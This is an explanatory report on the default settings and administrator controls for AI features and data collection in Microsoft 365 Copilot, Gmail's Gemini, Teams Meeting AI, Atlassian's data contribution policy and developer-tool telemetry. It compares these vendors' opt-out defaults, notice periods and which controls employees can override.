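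Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* points out that the emails and files Copilot adds to a prompt are sent with it. Microsoft encrypts all of this data in transit. TechRadar notes that a model can only work on readable data, so this encryption does not prevent the contents from being processed outside the EU.

Stored files, emails and Copilot history remain inside the EU Data Boundary, but Microsoft may store "limited pseudonymized data" elsewhere for security and operations. Microsoft's subprocessor list defines pseudonymous identifiers as ones Microsoft generates that don't directly identify a person but could do so in combination with other information. For example, a log might replace an employee's name with a code. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), an article by the software licensing consultancy schneider.im, points out that such data is still personal data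 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and that Microsoft doesn't define precisely what the "limited" data includes.

Only tenants that signed up in an EU or EFTA country are eligible for flex routing. Microsoft excludes those that have bought its multi-geo service, which lets customers store data in several regions. Flex routing is on by default for eligible tenants created after March 25, 2026.

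Existing tenants received one of two notices. Most of the public discussion concerned the one announcing that flex routing would be turned on, which itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces. Microsoft posted it on Good Friday, April 3, and the change took effect on April 17. The blogger Valiukas complained that this gave administrators two weeks. Microsoft also warned that it could take up to a week to apply a change to the setting. An administrator who discovered flex routing on April 17 and turned it off that day might therefore have had prompts leaving Europe until April 24.

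In the other notice, Microsoft told administrators that flex routing was off and would stay off unless they enabled it. According to schneider.im, Microsoft told the Dutch technology site Tweakers that large businesses, schools and universities, and public bodies might have this setting. The exemption covered the customers with the strictest rules and left the default-on version mainly to smaller companies, which are less likely to have someone reading Microsoft's notices over Easter. Because the exemption depended on how Microsoft had classified a customer, administrators had to check the setting in their own tenant to be sure.

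An administrator who knows about flex routing can refuse it fairly easily. Selecting "Do not allow flex routing" in the Microsoft 365 admin center also keeps it off in Copilot Studio and Dynamics 365 (Microsoft's business software), even though those products have their own admin center. An administrator who wants to allow flex routing for Microsoft 365 but not for those products has to use both admin centers.

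### OpenAI as a subprocessor

Until July 2026, OpenAI supplied models for Copilot that Microsoft ran. That month, OpenAI began running some of them itself. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a new setting for OpenAI-operated models appeared on July 9 and was initially off. On July 24, Microsoft would turn it on for eligible customers that had taken no action.

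Under this schedule, "disabled" could mean either off by the administrator's choice or off only until the default changed. An administrator who opened the page on July 15 would have found the setting disabled, as a cautious company would want, but still had to select "No users" to keep it that way. Otherwise, the setting would be enabled nine days later. GitHub's unconfigured policies had caused the same problem.

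The first model to arrive this way was GPT-5.6, which Microsoft also runs on Azure OpenAI, so an employee cannot tell from the model's name whose computers will process a prompt. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, found it unclear in August how Copilot's menu would distinguish the two versions. An organization that refuses OpenAI as a subprocessor still has the Azure versions.

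Who operates the model affects where data goes and which audits cover it. Topedia Blog's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* explains that OpenAI-operated models are inside the EU Data Boundary, with some exceptions, but outside the commitments to process data in a particular country. A German company's prompts should therefore normally stay in Europe, while an Australian company's may leave Australia. Jain (2026), in *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*, lists security attestations that Azure OpenAI has and the OpenAI-operated service lacks, including PCI DSS (for payment card data), HITRUST (a security framework common in US health care) and the strictest level of FedRAMP. A company that approved Copilot because of one of these attestations would need to review its decision.

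Jain also found a second Microsoft notice that described the OpenAI setting as opt-in and gave no date for turning it on. Jain suggests that this notice went to customers with special compliance needs or contracts. That is plausible given what happened with flex routing, but Jain cites no statement from Microsoft confirming it. Administrators who relied on a colleague's copy of the notice could easily have had the wrong version.

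### Automatic installation of the Copilot app

Microsoft also announced in September 2025 that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on employees' Windows computers that have its desktop office programs (Microsoft, 2025). The app puts Copilot's chat, search and agents in one place. Installation required a version of the office programs that first reached customers in early December. Microsoft later paused the rollout "due to a technical issue", which it did not describe, and resumed it from mid-June to mid-July 2026.

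The app installs automatically in the background for everyone who uses the machine. Administrators can opt out in a separate admin center for the office programs. Machines that receive feature updates only twice a year don't get the app. If an employee uninstalls it, Microsoft does not reinstall it.

Microsoft exempts customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The exemption depends on the tenant's location rather than the device's, so a US company's laptop in France still gets the app. The EEA is slightly smaller than the EU Data Boundary, which includes Switzerland, so a Swiss company is inside the boundary but still gets the app by default.

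The Copilot app's presence on a machine no longer shows that the company's IT staff decided to install it. An installed app does not by itself send the company's documents anywhere, and the same employees may already have had access to the web version.

### Three tenants with untouched settings

Suppose three private companies subscribe to Microsoft 365 Copilot. One is in the US, and the other two set up their tenants in the EU, one in 2020 and one in April 2026. None has multi-geo, all received the default-on version of each notice, and no administrator has opened the relevant pages. These are their settings on December 5, 2026.

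| Setting | US tenant | EU tenant from 2020 | EU tenant from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude throughout Copilot | On since January 7 | Off, due to turn on December 9 | Off, due to turn on December 9 |
| Claude in the office programs only | Not needed, since Claude is on everywhere | On since May 4 | On from the start |
| Flex routing | No such setting | On since April 17 | On from the start |
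| OpenAI-operated models | On since July 24 | On since July 24 | On since July 24 |
| Automatic Copilot app | Yes, on eligible machines | No | No |

Suppose an employee of the company with the 2020 tenant asks Copilot in Excel to find late payers in a list of invoices. Claude may process the list in the United States. If the employee then asks Copilot Chat to summarize an email thread when demand is high, one of Microsoft's own data centers in Canada may process the request. In March, both requests would by default have stayed within the EU Data Boundary, apart from its standing exceptions. The invoices and emails are still stored in Europe, so an administrator who checks file locations will see no difference.

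If that administrator turns off only flex routing, the emails stay in Europe but the invoices can still go to Anthropic. Turning off only Claude keeps the invoices from Anthropic, but the emails can still leave Europe. Until Claude's processing moves to Europe, the company has to turn off both to keep inference there. It can leave OpenAI's models on if it accepts OpenAI as a supplier and the exceptions that apply to OpenAI.

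The two EU tenants end up with the same settings, but the older company could have refused them in advance. The newer one started with flex routing and Claude in the office programs turned on, so its administrator would have had to find them while setting up everything else.

### Microsoft's safeguards and reasons

Microsoft's main safeguard is its contracts with subprocessors, which let them use customer data only to provide the service Microsoft hired them for and forbid them to train their models on it. Microsoft assesses suppliers' security and privacy before approving them, and says it monitors them afterward. It publishes the list of subprocessors and automatically notifies administrators in the EEA and the UK when the list changes. OpenAI joined the list on June 23, a month before its models were turned on by default, so customers who followed the list had more warning than those who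 relied on the July notice.

In January 2026, customers using Claude gained the protection of Microsoft's agreements, which they had lacked in the autumn of 2025. But these agreements govern what Anthropic may do with the data. A company whose own rules or client contracts forbid processing in the United States would still break them by having data processed there, even if Anthropic fully complied with the agreements.

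Microsoft says it added Claude to offer a choice of leading models, gave OpenAI its new role to get new models sooner, and introduced flex routing to keep Copilot's performance consistent. Berry adds a commercial motive for Claude, since a second supplier makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. Customers may well want all of these things. Even Office 365 IT Pros, one of the sharper critics of the defaults, planned to turn Claude on because its results in Researcher were better.

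### The critics' objections

Office 365 IT Pros objected to the precedent set by flex routing. The blog argued that European organizations could previously assume Microsoft would make any change affecting data location opt-in. Now they must treat every notice in the Message Center, where Microsoft announces changes to administrators, as a possible compliance problem. The blog also doubted that Copilot's few users used it heavily enough to exhaust Europe's capacity, but it gave no figures on load.

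Proton, which sells privacy-focused software, objected that flex routing puts the burden of compliance on customers who may not know the feature is on, according to TechRadar. Proton has an interest in criticizing Microsoft, a competitor, but Microsoft's own instructions confirm that the burden falls on customers, since they encourage all administrators to check that the setting fits their company's requirements.

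Berry advised customers with any open questions about Anthropic to disable it at once and decide later. Disabling it first makes sense for a company whose client contracts require documents to stay in Europe, but works less well for one that already relies on features that need Claude.

### What refusing costs

Organizations that refuse Anthropic's models now lose more Copilot features than they did in January. Berry wrote that month in *Data Risks* (2026) that they would lose little, because Claude was optional in most features and the default OpenAI model kept working. The exceptions were Anthropic's agents for creating Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, for which Microsoft offered no equivalent. By June, Berry reported that Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint would not work without Anthropic. *How to Enable Anthropic AI Models in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (reshmee.netlify.app) describes this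 happening in an EU tenant, where Cowork suddenly stopped working for the author, who had been trying it out the week before.

Customers lose less, so far, by refusing OpenAI as a subprocessor. Microsoft warns that some features may be unavailable, and new models may arrive later, but Copilot keeps the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs. Microsoft names no feature that a customer would lose without flex routing. Answers would probably be slower or less reliable at busy times, but Microsoft has published no figures for estimating the effect.

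An administrator can also allow Anthropic or OpenAI for selected people. For example, a company could give Claude to its marketing staff but not its legal department. After December 9, this will be the main way to restrict Claude without blocking it entirely, because companies will no longer be able to limit it to the office programs. A company that accepts Claude in Excel but doesn't want it searching email for Copilot Chat will have to decide who may use it.

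## Gmail and Microsoft Teams: whether the administrator or the employee decides

In Gmail and Microsoft Teams, some administrator settings for AI features only set a default, so an employee can turn a feature back on after the administrator has turned it off. A default may be enough for an organization that merely prefers to avoid a feature, but one that has promised to keep AI away from a client's email needs a setting that employees cannot reverse.

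### Gmail's defaults

On November 10, 2026, Google began turning on two features of its AI assistant, Gemini, for all users aged 18 or over of Google Workspace, its email and office programs for organizations (Google, 2026). AI Overview puts a summary at the top of a long email thread. "Help me write" drafts an email from a short instruction or rewrites an existing draft. Previously, only personal accounts and certain Workspace plans had these features. Google allowed up to 15 days for the rollout and said users could turn the features off.

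Both features work only for people who have Gmail's "smart features" turned on (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*). Smart features have three settings that control how Google may use a person's content and activity. One covers Gmail, Chat and Meet, another covers all of Workspace, and the third covers other Google products, such as Maps. Google leaves them off by default for organizations in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on everywhere else. A company in Chicago could therefore get email summaries in November without anyone there doing anything, while a company in London would get them only for employees who had turned smart features on.

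An administrator can choose a different default for the organization, but Google says "users can override the default in their individual settings". Alamo (2026) calls this "a default, not a lock" in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*.

Employees may also override the administrator's choice for reasons unrelated to AI summaries. According to Alamo, Google offers no switch for the summaries alone, so refusing them means turning off smart features. The setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet also controls the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs and the text suggestions that appear as people type, so an employee who wants the tabs back has to turn it on again. Since AI Overview needs both the Gmail setting and the Workspace one, an administrator should be able to keep the tabs by turning off only the Workspace setting, though this still removes personalized search and the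 other Gemini features in Workspace.

### Which Google controls bind employees

Google says in its November post that administrators can disable Gemini in Gmail. The linked instructions describe a separate on/off switch for Gemini in each Workspace service, which an administrator can apply to everyone or to chosen departments. Google describes no way for an employee to reverse the administrator's setting. But only the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus plans and some education plans include the switch, while the November change brought the new features to organizations on every plan. 9to5Google reported that administrators had looked for a way to turn Gemini off and found none in their settings.

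Even where the switch exists, it controls where people can use Gemini more than what Gemini can read. Google gives the example of an employee whose organization has turned Gemini off in Drive, Google's file storage service. The employee can still open Gemini in Gmail and ask about a file in Drive. An employee whose administrator has turned Gemini off in Gmail could likewise open Gemini in Google Docs and ask about an email.

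Most plans include a separate control that limits what Gemini can search. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains that administrators can stop Gemini from actively searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat for material to use in its answers. All four sources are on by default. If the administrator turns Gmail off as a source, Gemini no longer searches the mailbox, but it can still use an email that the employee has open or specifically refers to. Employees may also lose AI Overviews in Gmail search. Google warns that sources which are optional for a feature today may become essential later, so turning one off may eventually disable features that now work without it.

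Employees have no such choice with Gemini Enterprise, a Google AI product that organizations license separately. Administrators turn the service on or off, and "there is no end-user setting", according to Google (2026).

In May 2026 Google added an AI control center to its administrators' website. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows who is using Gemini and in which programs, with links to the settings that control it. The dashboard also brings together protections such as classification labels and data protection rules, and marks some planned settings "Coming soon". The usage figures could help an administrator check whether employees are following a ban. However, among business plans, Google offers the dashboard only with Enterprise Standard and Plus, which already include the switch for Gemini in Gmail.

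Administrators have less power to require Gemini than to block it. On any plan, employees can disable all of Workspace's Gemini features for themselves by turning off smart features in Workspace.

### The new switch in Teams meetings

Microsoft Teams, a program for chat and video meetings, has several AI features that Microsoft collectively calls Meeting AI. Copilot answers questions about what people have said in the meeting, Facilitator takes shared notes and can offer information unprompted, and Intelligent Recap produces a summary afterward. Under Microsoft's default policy, employees with a Copilot license could use Copilot once someone started a transcript. Microsoft made the Facilitator app available to whole organizations by default in 2025 but left it off in each meeting until a licensed user turned it on.

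In the summer of 2026, news sites reported that Microsoft would let people turn these features off during a meeting. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Teams* attributed the change to frustration with Facilitator, which listened to meetings and made unrequested suggestions. Moore (2026) went further in its headline, *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*. But Microsoft (2026) had announced the option on May 22 and had described a similar one for Copilot by January, so a revolt in July cannot have caused the change, though earlier complaints may have played a part.

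The switch also arrived later than those reports suggested. Microsoft postponed it from June to July and eventually to the second half of September. During the delay, Microsoft changed the switch so that turning off Meeting AI also stops recording and transcription, which leaves the AI nothing to draw on later. An organizer therefore can't keep recording while turning the AI off for a sensitive part of the meeting.

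Asböck (2026), in *New Meeting AI toggle to control Copilot and Facilitator in Microsoft Teams*, adds that starting a transcript turns Meeting AI on, so both have to stay off to keep AI out of a meeting. Only organizers and presenters with a Copilot license get the switch. Everyone else, including a client on the call, sees an indicator that the AI is running but can't stop it.

Recap got its own setting in November. It starts with Copilot by default, but the organizer can now prevent that, according to Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off* (2026). A licensed user can still start it manually. Microsoft has also begun to offer recaps without saving a transcript. A company that avoids transcripts because it doesn't want a written record of its meetings could now end up with an AI-written summary.

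### What Teams administrators can enforce

The administrator's policy for Copilot in Teams has four values, and meeting organizers can override three of them, including "Off". If the administrator selects "Off", new meetings start with Copilot off, but any organizer can turn it on in the meeting's options. Organizers can't override the default value, "On with saved transcript required". An administrator can therefore use this policy to require transcripts wherever people use Copilot, but not to ban Copilot from meetings.

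According to Microsoft's notice about the new switch, it will not appear if policy disables Meeting AI. But even with the policy set to "Off", an organizer can still allow Copilot before the meeting begins. Turning off transcription for some employees doesn't reliably block Copilot either. If the organizer sets it to work only during the meeting, it can use temporary speech data that Teams deletes afterward. If the organizer sets it to work after the meeting too, as the default policy requires, those employees can't use it unless another participant with permission starts a transcript. An administrator who wants to be sure can withhold Copilot licenses from those employees and block the Facilitator app.

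Microsoft can also change a policy that administrators have left alone. In August 2025 it announced that Copilot would stop saving transcripts by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Transcription Behavior Changing for Teams Meetings* (2025) explained that Microsoft manages the default meeting policy and can adjust it, and predicted that the change would not affect organizations with customized policies. Microsoft later extended the notice to customized policies that nobody had modified since June 2024. To keep the existing value, administrators had to select a different one and then change it back, so that it would count as their choice. Microsoft dropped the plan in May 2026.

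### Personal Copilot subscriptions on work files

Even if an organization decides not to buy Copilot, its employees can also use it on company documents through their personal subscriptions. An employee signs in to Word with both a work account and a personal one, opens a company document, and uses the Copilot that comes with the personal subscription (Baroudi, 2025, *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*). Baroudi, who works at Microsoft, announced this in October 2025, although Microsoft had scheduled the underlying feature for March of that year.

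Microsoft lets employees of commercial customers use personal Copilot on work files by default. Administrators control this with a policy called "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents", and leaving the policy unconfigured has the same effect as enabling it. Disabling it blocks personal Copilot on work files for the whole organization or for selected users, and employees can't undo that. Microsoft always keeps this access off for US government customers and for the version of Microsoft 365 that the company 21Vianet operates.

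A personal subscription is less risky with Microsoft 365 than on GitHub, where a personal Copilot plan can put an employer's code under the terms for individuals. In Microsoft 365, data protection depends on which account opened the file, so the company's agreement with Microsoft still applies. Copilot can work with the open document but can't search the company's other files.

Baroudi argues that employees will bring AI tools to work anyway, and that this feature is safer than tools nobody has vetted. Some commenters on the post agreed, including one who welcomed the feature as a way for colleagues to try Copilot before the company paid for it. Others objected that Microsoft should have made it opt-in. One had disabled it almost immediately, partly because it pressured staff to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues. A Microsoft employee replied that IT departments remained in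 control because they could turn the feature off. That is true of departments that know about the policy, but it doesn't address the complaint that Microsoft had already turned the feature on.

### Banning AI summaries of client email

Take an accounting firm in Chicago that uses Gmail on Google's Business Standard plan and decides that nobody may use AI to summarize client email. Its administrator can consider these steps:

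| Step | What it prevents | What an employee can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Set smart features to off by default | Automatic summaries for employees who keep the default | Turn smart features back on |
| Turn off Gmail as a source for Workspace Intelligence | Gemini searching the mailbox | Ask Gemini about an email that is open or that they refer to |
| Turn off Gemini in Gmail | Summaries and drafting inside Gmail | Ask about an email from Gemini in another program |
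| Turn off the Gemini app's access to Workspace | The separate Gemini app retrieving email | Paste the email into the app |

The Business Standard plan doesn't include the switch for Gemini in Gmail, so the firm can't enforce its ban with Google's settings. It can make summaries less likely, but they return if an employee turns smart features back on. The firm has to tell its staff about the rule and rely on them to follow it.

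Moving to Enterprise Standard would let the administrator turn Gemini off in Gmail. To stop employees from asking Gemini about their email in Docs, Chat and the other Workspace services, the administrator would have to turn it off there too. Employees then couldn't use Gemini in those services for work unrelated to clients, although the firm could limit the ban to the departments that handle client email. None of these settings would stop an employee from copying a message into another chatbot.

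If the same firm used Outlook, its employees could use Copilot there through personal subscriptions, even if the firm had bought no Copilot licenses. To prevent this, the administrator would have to disable the policy on multiple accounts. The firm might not realize there was anything to turn off, but if someone knew to look for the setting, the firm would have stronger control in this respect than on its Gmail plan.

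### Employee choice and the employer's responsibility

Employees have a good claim to decide about data that mainly concerns themselves. Smart features use a person's activity to personalize their programs, which an employee may not want even if the employer does. A meeting's organizer may also know better than an administrator when the conversation is about to become sensitive. In both cases, it makes sense to let the employee turn the feature off.

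Turning a feature on against the employer's wishes is different when the data belongs to a client. When a user turns on smart features, Google treats this as agreement to let it use "your Workspace content", but an email thread about a client's taxes contains other people's information. Under EU law, the employer is usually the controller of that information and remains responsible for how its staff and suppliers handle it, even if an employee turned the feature on.

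Letting Gemini summarize an email may add little risk. Google already stores the email, says it doesn't use it to train its generative AI models, and gives Gemini only what the employee is allowed to see. A firm that has promised clients only to keep their email confidential could reasonably let its staff choose whether to use summaries. If the firm has promised not to use AI on that email, it can't leave the choice to staff, because a summary would break the promise however carefully Google handles the data.

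The fairest arrangement for client data lets either the administrator or the employee refuse. Google's Enterprise plans come close, because Gemini works in Gmail only if the administrator allows it and the employee has smart features on. A cautious administrator can therefore deny employees a tool they would find useful, but employees can at least ask the employer to reconsider. Google's cheaper plans let only the employee refuse, even though a small accounting firm can owe its clients the same confidentiality as a large one.

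## Atlassian and code editors: usage data collected alongside AI features

Turning off an AI feature may not stop the vendor from collecting data to improve its AI. Atlassian, whose programs companies use to plan and document their work, has one setting for where its AI features appear and another for whether it can use a customer's data to improve its products for everyone. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* describe the settings as "independent of each other". A company can therefore ban Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, and still contribute the text of its tasks and documents.

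### Atlassian's data contribution policy

Atlassian's "data contribution" policy took effect on August 17, 2026. Until then, Atlassian had used the data covered by the policy only to improve service for the customer it came from. According to Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*, administrators started to receive the new settings on April 16, and all were due to have them by May 19. That left 90 days to decide before the policy took effect, while GitHub gave 28 days for its new defaults.

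The policy covers Jira (task and bug tracking), Confluence (shared documents), Jira Service Management (support requests), Rovo, and some connectors that bring in data from other companies' tools. Atlassian doesn't yet use data from Bitbucket, its code-hosting service, so the policy covers a customer's bug reports in Jira but not its code in Bitbucket.

Atlassian divides the data into two types. In-app data is what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page or the title, description and comments of a Jira task. Metadata is a broader category than its name suggests, and Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* splits it in two:

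- **Content attributes** are numbers and labels taken or derived from the content, such as a page's readability score, a sprint's end date or the classification "sales work item".
- **Common patterns** are words, phrases and topics that recur across many customers. Atlassian takes them from searches and their results, from conversations with Rovo, and from items that customers define themselves, such as a custom task type.

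Metadata can therefore include words that employees typed into a chat, provided that people at other companies typed them too.

The defaults depend on what the customer pays, as Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* explains:

| Plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | Always on | On, but the customer can turn it off |
| Premium | Always on | Off, but the customer can turn it on |
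| Enterprise | On, but the customer can turn it off | Off, but the customer can turn it on |

### Who can refuse

Only the Enterprise plan has a setting to turn metadata contribution on or off, but some organizations contribute no data. Atlassian's *Data contribution settings availability* lists the exempt customers as those that manage their own encryption keys, those on its Government Cloud or Isolated Cloud, those with HIPAA compliance (for US health data), and certain other government and financial customers. Schools and universities are not exempt, even when a government runs them.

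Atlassian applies the settings of the highest active plan, including trials, to the whole organization, so a company with Enterprise Jira and free Confluence can turn off metadata contribution for both. If the company downgrades from Enterprise, Atlassian turns metadata contribution back on after giving 30 days' notice. GitHub, by contrast, kept explicit refusals in place when it changed its defaults.

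In *Premium customers*, Farrier (2026) asked on Atlassian's forum whether a Premium customer could opt out of metadata collection without buying Enterprise. They cannot, unless one of the exemptions applies. Atlassian stresses that it de-identifies all metadata before using it to improve products for everyone. That can't be the reason for denying other customers a choice, because Atlassian also de-identifies Enterprise customers' metadata and still lets them opt out.

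An administrator can leave in-app contribution on and exclude particular Confluence or Jira spaces, but Atlassian starts using data from a new space as soon as someone creates it, without the 30-day delay that applies to a new app. A company with a few sensitive projects is therefore safer turning contribution off for the whole organization and then including the spaces it is willing to share.

### What de-identification protects

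Atlassian says it removes information that directly identifies a person, such as names and email addresses, and aggregates the data before using it to improve products for all customers. Its example is a Jira task titled "Fix login error on iOS after the latest mobile update". The title is in-app data, and the estimate of the work needed ("Story points: 3") is metadata. Neither contains a name to remove, but the title reveals a fault in a company's product.

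De-identification protects an employee's identity better than an employer's secrets. If a task is titled "Move Fabrikam's customer records before the merger", deleting people's names would still leave the merger exposed. For common patterns, Atlassian also filters out rare data that might be unique to one customer. That filter would probably catch this title, although Atlassian doesn't say how many customers must share a phrase for it to be kept. Atlassian applies the same filter when it extracts recurring phrases from in-app data, but doesn't say that it filters all in-app data this way. For the rest, the customer has to rely on aggregation, and Atlassian doesn't explain how it aggregates a sentence.

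Atlassian may keep some data, such as common patterns, for up to seven years, but only if it has combined the data so that it no longer belongs to any identifiable customer. If a customer opts out, Atlassian promises to remove that customer's in-app data from the shared datasets within 30 days and content attributes within 90, and to retrain any models it trained on them. It can do this only if it still knows which customer the data came from. Atlassian can't trace the seven-year data to a customer, so opting out stops new contributions to that data but doesn't withdraw old ones.

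The same distinction affects where the data is stored. If a customer has chosen a region for its data, that choice still applies to the in-app data it contributes. But Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* says the company is "unable to apply" the choice once it has combined the data across customers.

Atlassian forbids the outside companies that supply its AI models from training on customer data, but Atlassian (2026) says it may itself use metadata to fine-tune (further train) open-source models that it runs. The article that says this is titled "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training", so a customer who reads only the title would be misled.

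### Code editors and command-line tools

Programs on a developer's machine also report to their makers, and the reports range from crash statistics to the full text of AI prompts.

| Program | What it sends | Can that include code? | Default | Can an administrator enforce "off"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code telemetry | Crashes, errors and use of features | Not in the categories Microsoft describes | On | Yes, but some extensions ignore the policy |
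| JetBrains "detailed code-related data" | Edit history, terminal commands, AI prompts and answers | Yes | Off for organizations, on for free non-commercial licenses | Yes, and it stays off until an administrator allows it |
| GitHub CLI telemetry | Commands, names of options, details of the machine | Not in GitHub's published example | On | GitHub describes settings on each machine, but no central policy |

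**VS Code.** When the telemetry setting is "all", the editor sends crash reports, reports of lesser errors, and data about how people use its features. "Error" drops the usage data, "crash" leaves only crash reports, and "off" stops all three. According to Microsoft's *Telemetry*, error reports can include the sequence of functions running when something failed, after Microsoft has removed the user's file paths. Microsoft also receives a scrambled version of the computer's network hardware address, which lets it recognize the machine without knowing whose it is.

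These levels don't affect the prompts and code that Copilot sends. VS Code also contacts online services to find updates and extensions and to sync settings, and these services have their own switches.

An extension can also change what data the editor's telemetry setting controls. The VS Code extension for CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code, once sent usage data only if the user had specifically opted in. According to GitHub's *Telemetry in CodeQL for Visual Studio Code*, GitHub now collects the data whenever the editor's telemetry is on. A developer who had left the editor's telemetry on and never agreed to CodeQL's would have started sending data to GitHub without changing either setting.

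JetBrains, the Czech company that makes IntelliJ IDEA and other widely used IDEs (code editors with other development tools built in), asked for much more data. In *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), it announced a program to collect what developers edit, the commands they run and their exchanges with AI. According to its *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (2026), the data includes "the full text of inputs sent by the IDE to the large language model", source code among them. After user feedback, JetBrains postponed the program to version 2025.3.1 of its editors and made opting out easier.

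JetBrains' data-sharing program is on by default only for individuals with a free non-commercial license. They can opt out, and JetBrains promised to show them a notice before collecting anything. Individuals who pay have to opt in. On an organization's licenses, an administrator must first allow collection, and then each developer decides whether to agree. A company can also sign a contract to share data from everyone, and then its developers can't refuse.

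Of the three, JetBrains has the default that best protects an employer, even though it collects the most sensitive data. The main gap, as with personal Copilot plans, arises when a developer uses a free non-commercial license on company code, which the license isn't meant for.

Leaving JetBrains's data-sharing program takes longer than leaving Atlassian's. JetBrains (2025) says it keeps the data for a year after a user stops sharing and may continue training models on it during that time. It may also keep using a model after deleting the data it was trained on. JetBrains promises a way to request earlier removal of the data.

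JetBrains offers free subscriptions to a limited number of companies that agree to share data. Atlassian's Standard and Premium customers can't withhold metadata, even though they pay for their subscriptions.

**GitHub CLI**, GitHub's command-line tool for managing projects, began sending telemetry by default with version 2.91.0 in April 2026. Masiero's *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection* reports that GitHub first mentioned this only in its release notes and documentation, and later announced it on its blog. The documentation lists more than 20 telemetry fields.

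GitHub's published example of the data the tool sends includes the command and the names of its options, the operating system, the time, a device number, and a field for the AI agent, if any, that ran the command. The example command installs a "skill" (a package of instructions for an AI agent) from a public project, so the data also includes the names of the project and its owner.

A developer can opt out of this telemetry with a configuration setting or an environment variable, which is a value that programs read from the operating system. An administrator could set the variable on every company machine, but a developer can usually change it for their own session. GitHub doesn't collect the telemetry from people who use the tool with Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. Opting out doesn't affect the tool's extensions, Copilot, or Copilot's command-line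 tool, which GitHub (2026) says "handle data collection separately".

Data without a person's name can still identify an employer. A command-line tool from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, sends what the company calls anonymous statistics. According to the company's *Anonymous usage statistics*, the service looks up the owner of the network the data came from, typically the user's internet provider or employer, and records the owner's name but not the network address.

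The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes five data flows, apart from inference, in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each with its own control. Usage metrics never include code or prompts. A feedback report includes a copy of the conversation and its code, but only developers who choose to send a report share this data. For developers who sign in through the Claude apps gateway, metrics, error reports and survey ratings are off and no setting can turn them on, which gives an employer more assurance than disabling them with an environment variable.

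### Checking what the tools send

Some vendors let customers inspect the telemetry. GitHub's command-line tool has a logging mode that displays the data without sending it, but only for the command being run. The tool's source code is public, so a company with the expertise can check that the display is accurate. VS Code can show telemetry events as it sends them. It can also list the events it could send, but the list includes an extension's events only if the extension's developer has supplied them.

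Independent measurements of AI coding assistants' network traffic are harder to find. The closest is *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of security and privacy problems that users of AI code editors described online. It found that 11.9% of the privacy issues involved tools that transmitted telemetry or sensitive data without consent, sometimes unencrypted. In one case, a Reddit user said that Trae, a code editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance, kept contacting more than five ByteDance-related domains even while idle.

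The study captured no network traffic, and its percentage is a share of complaints, so it can't show how many tools send data without consent or how much they send. People also complain only about what they notice, and few developers watch their network connections. A proper test would record and decrypt a tool's traffic while a developer does the same work with telemetry on and then off.

### Why vendors want the data, and why turning off AI doesn't stop it

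JetBrains argues that AI companies train most models on the same public code, which doesn't resemble the large, complicated projects professionals work on. It had already trained models on its own employees' data and called the results "promising". JetBrains wants the prompts, the answers and the edits that followed because ordinary telemetry can show that people use an AI feature, but not whether the suggested code worked. This data is also commercially valuable because competitors can't get it from the public internet.

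As an example of what it hopes to learn, Atlassian describes an employee who asks Rovo what "ML" stands for. The employee may want "machine learning" at a software company and "maximum load" at a manufacturer, and data from many customers helps Rovo give the right answer. GitHub has the more modest aim of learning whether people use a new command, so that it can redesign the command or make it easier to find if they don't.

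Much of this data comes from ordinary use of the products, outside their AI features. Turning off Rovo stops employees from producing new Rovo conversations, but they still write Jira tasks, which are useful for training even if their authors never use AI. Likewise, VS Code reports crashes and feature use from developers who have never opened Copilot.

The policy changed what Atlassian may do with customer data already on its servers. The data doesn't have to move to another company, so, as with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a customer's firewall can't prevent the new use.

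### Copilot Cowork and data about employees' work

Microsoft now collects data about how employees use its AI and shows the results to their employer. In November 2026, it began sorting the tasks people give Copilot Cowork into a fixed list of use cases, such as "executive summary writing". KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* reports that the feature also classifies sessions with other AI agents. The feature is on by default for tenants that have joined Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, and have at least 50 Copilot licenses.

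Cowork itself was "off by default" when it became generally available in June, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026). A company could therefore choose to use Cowork and then get the classification without separately choosing that.

Microsoft's software classifies the work using an employee's job title and role, data about their use of AI tools, and "key phrases from emails, meetings, and documents". It can apparently use email that the employee never gave to Cowork. Microsoft warns that these signals may change. The labels are general, so documentation for a secret project, for instance, might get the label "Functional requirements definition", without the project's name.

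Microsoft bills for Cowork by use, and it says the classification helps organizations see which kinds of work consume the most credits. A related feature, also on by default, estimates the value of each use case. Employers have good reason to want this information before they spend more, but employees may reasonably object to software reading their email to work out what they do, even if their manager sees only totals. Microsoft says that administrators and leaders get only aggregated results, nobody else can see an individual's classifications, and Microsoft doesn't see the underlying content. It also says the results are meant to show trends and not "to audit individual interactions".

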